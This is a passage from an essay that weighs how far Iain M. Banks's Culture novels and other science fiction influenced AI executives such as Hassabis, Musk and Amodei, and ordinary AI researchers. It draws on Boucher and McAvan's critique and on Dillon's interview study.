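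Hassabis's stated aims also differ from what Banks wrote. He calls AI "the ultimate tool for science", but Banks's Minds are citizens with their own votes and hobbies, not tools. If he were working from the novels, he would have had to leave that out. He can't have missed the objection to living under Minds, because the hero of *Consider Phlebas* makes it. Horza fights for the Idirans, whose religion he doesn't share, because he thinks the Culture's people have let machines rule them and he would rather be on the side of life, however fallible and short-sighted.

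Hassabis also predicted at Stanford that people will look back in ten years and realize they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". "Singularity" is Vinge's word, but by 2026 so many people used it that we can't tell from this remark whether Hassabis had read him. The image also differs from Vinge's, since someone in the foothills can see where the mountain is, whereas Vinge described a wall that nobody could see through.

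### A self-description and some ships

In June 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He had read at least some of the books with care. In December 2019 he suggested *Excession* as a possible favorite but recommended starting with *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail*, which is sensible advice because *Excession* is hard for newcomers to follow. Boucher and McAvan report that the company that manages his private fortune is registered as Excession. According to Big Think, he also named three landing drones at his rocket company, SpaceX, after starships from Banks's books. The drones are floating platforms on which rockets land, though Boucher and McAvan mistake them for rockets.

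Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) opens with the 2018 post in which Musk called himself a utopian anarchist, and contrasts it with his later support for Donald Trump. The contrast suggests that the label committed him to very little, though it doesn't prove the post was insincere, since his politics could have changed in seven years. Banks's anarchists have no money and own almost nothing except their thoughts, and Musk took the label without giving up his fortune. Of all his statements and gestures, the names he borrowed from Banks's ships are the weakest evidence of his beliefs, because a person can be fond of a series with funny ship names and reject everything else in it.

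Boucher and McAvan write that Musk seems to expect superintelligent AI to treat humans as pets unless people prevent it, which recalls Banks's line about passengers, pets and parasites. If Musk got this worry from the novels, he drew a darker conclusion from them than Banks did. But people had compared humans to the pets of clever machines long before Banks wrote the Culture novels, so the resemblance alone can't show where Musk got the idea.

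Other technology executives have said even less. Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Jeff Bezos called the Culture series a huge personal favorite while Amazon, which he founded, was planning a television adaptation, so he was also promoting a product. Sam Altman of OpenAI is a doubtful case because Boucher and McAvan list him in their abstract among the executives who have declared a preference for Banks, but say in the article only that commentators often associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

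### Have the executives misread their favorite books?

In December 2023 the novelist Charles Stross accused technology billionaires of trying to make the science fiction of their youth come true. Boucher and McAvan quote the joke he used to sum up the problem, in which an author invents a device called the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross thinks the billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for plans, and that everyone else is being forced to go along.

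The charge fits some books much better than others. It would be a fair charge against anyone who read *A Fire Upon the Deep* and then switched on an untested superintelligence. But Banks meant the Culture as a place worth wanting, not a warning, and was proud of it, so a reader who wants to live there has understood him. Such a reader may be wrong to think that a private company could build it. Some executives may also take dystopias as the warnings their authors intended, which is nearly the opposite of Stross's complaint. The journalist Sam Freedman, whom Boucher and McAvan quote alongside Stross, argues that today's technology leaders see the grim cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and 1990s as prophecies of a world they must escape.

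Readers of the same books have also gone into opposite careers. Yudkowsky read Vinge and Banks and came to think that superintelligence could kill everyone, while others who love Banks are trying to build it. A novel can make an idea vivid enough for someone to devote their life to it, but apparently doesn't determine whether they will work for or against it.

Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, draw on executives' posts, interviews and essays, press articles about the executives' reading, and a close reading of the Culture novels. They think the novels give the executives a ready-made justification. AI companies say that AI of roughly human ability will first put many people out of work, and that superintelligence will then bring abundance for all. The Culture, they think, offers an attractive picture of that abundance, while Special Circumstances, which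 does the Culture's dirty work for good ends, offers an excuse for the harm that comes first.

Boucher and McAvan connect this to a way of valuing the future that counts every life equally, including the lives of digital minds. Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>58</sup> such minds could one day exist. The ten billion people who may be alive in the middle of this century would make up one part in 10<sup>48</sup> of the total. Boucher and McAvan conclude that anyone who reasons this way can justify sacrificing nearly everyone alive for a small improvement in the distant future.

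The argument about abundance is plausible, because an executive who expects AI to eliminate jobs has an obvious use for a famous novel in which nobody needs a job. The argument about Special Circumstances is much weaker. In the remarks Boucher and McAvan quote, no executive appeals to it or weighs Bostrom's number against the lives of people now. Hassabis talks about coexistence, and Amodei talks about values that win. Boucher and McAvan's boldest claim, for which their evidence is the name of a company, is that Musk identifies with the mysterious sphere in *Excession* and sees himself as a superior intellect beyond ordinary morality.

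They also waver on whether the executives are misreading Banks. They call the problem a simplistic misreading of a complex author, but they also say that libertarian billionaires can use the novels because the novels make government by superintelligent machines on everyone's behalf seem normal. If that is right, the executives are drawing on something that is in the books.

How to judge laboratory heads' use of the Culture novels depends largely on whether superintelligence is coming, which the novels can't settle. Boucher and McAvan treat it as a science-fictional guess, so in their view a company that promises a life like the Culture's is offering people a fantasy in exchange for their jobs. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will think laboratory heads need some picture of how people could live with it, and will worry more if they have none.

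Boucher and McAvan write that science fiction has significantly influenced technology libertarians but doesn't strictly determine what they do. They reject the idea that the executives are simply trying to turn fiction into fact, and they expect the interest in Banks to pass. They are more cautious about cause and effect than Stross and much of the press. In the headline of a Spanish magazine article, *La ciencia ficción que leyeron (y malinterpretaron) los tecnoligarcas*, Díez (2026) accuses technology oligarchs of misreading science fiction.

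Raven, in *cultural critique commencing*, rejects the premise of the charge. He is rereading all of Banks's science fiction to test Jacobs's view that the Culture is a liberal utopia, not an anarchist one. If Jacobs is right, Raven argues, left-wing fans and free-market billionaires both admire the Culture because both are closer to the liberal center than they like to think. This reading fits Amodei, whose hopes for democracy and the rule of law are liberal. It fits Musk less well, since he called himself an anarchist. The absence of money in the Culture is another difficulty, because most liberals would want to keep money. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), blames the novelist rather than the reader, and tells readers to forget about effortless abundance and prepare for unintended consequences.

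### What ordinary AI researchers read

There are very few AI executives, and they choose their words for an audience. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard instead interviewed twenty practicing AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. Their pilot study, *What AI researchers read* (2022), also gathers earlier evidence from other sources. McCarty (2022) reports in *AI & SF?* that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard said empirical studies of the subject had been lacking.

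The interviews suggested that literature influences what people in the field research, their choice of career, and how they form a community, explain their work, think about ethics and imagine future societies. Dillon (2022) gives examples in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*. A researcher on network technology said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their ideas. Asimov's robot stories made another want to be an expert in cognitive robotics. A third, who works on computers that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie's detective novels had improved her understanding of people.

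Banks appears in two of the six areas. Researchers mentioned the Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars as models of where their work might lead, and the life of the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists, as a guide to a world without work. A major British AI research center has one communal area named after Banks and another after Asimov. One researcher took the names as a sign that reading both authors was important.

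Her remark suggests that working in AI can also lead people to these books, since she was already in the field when people in the room told her what to read. If other laboratories are similar, someone who joins one may read Banks to follow the conversation, and later remember the books as part of what drew them to the field. Dillon also sees a risk in this, because people who haven't read the same books may feel excluded, and the books that researchers mentioned seem to be mostly by white British and American men.

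Twenty people in one country can't show how common any of this is, and Dillon calls for larger studies. She also reviewed famous cases and concludes that claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be untrue or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine in 1945, though people often credit his fiction with inventing it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did spend six months trying to design a space elevator like one in Clarke's fiction, but he failed.

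### Influence or shared taste

People fascinated by thinking machines are likely both to read novels about them and to take jobs building them, so the two would go together even if the novels had no effect. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, another interview study, lists inspiration, reinforcement and shared culture as separate themes. The distinction helps because a book that inspires a career has to come before it, while one that reinforces an interest arrives when the interest already exists. A book that belongs to a shared culture may only give colleagues something to talk about.

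| Evidence | Example | Support for influence | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Hassabis calling the Culture novels formative | Moderate, if he remembers correctly | Notes or letters from when he read them |
| Use in an argument | Amodei on *The Player of Games* | Weak, since he may have held the view already | A record of what he thought before reading it |
| Self-presentation | Musk as a utopian anarchist | Weak, because the label cost him nothing | A decision against his own interests |
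| Naming | SpaceX's landing platforms | Very weak | A reason for the name that goes beyond liking it |

The evidence of influence is better for Yudkowsky than for any of the executives. He named the page that changed his plans, and his mailing list posts from the following years survive. His borrowings include Vinge's word for superintelligences and Egan's pronoun. These are stronger evidence than general agreement with the books, because a belief in abundance or in coexistence with AI could have come from many other places.

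Nothing so specific connects the AI companies to the Culture. The companies own their machines, and several employ researchers to work out what happens inside their models, but in the Culture nobody owns the Minds and mind reading is taboo. The novels may still have influenced the companies, since a reader can admire a distant future without copying its customs. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI has always been a science-fictional idea, and the influence of the genre as a whole would be hard to trace to any one book.

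A survey could test more directly whether these books drew people into AI. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, ran two surveys of British astronomers because the link between science fiction and their careers was familiar from anecdotes but lacked strong statistical support. A similar survey of AI researchers would need a comparison group. Even if 60 percent of them had read Banks, compared with 20 percent of other programmers, shared taste could explain the difference. The survey would also have to ask when people first wanted to work on AI and when they first read one of the books. If most had decided on AI before reading Banks, he can't be what drew them into the field, even if they later found his books formative.
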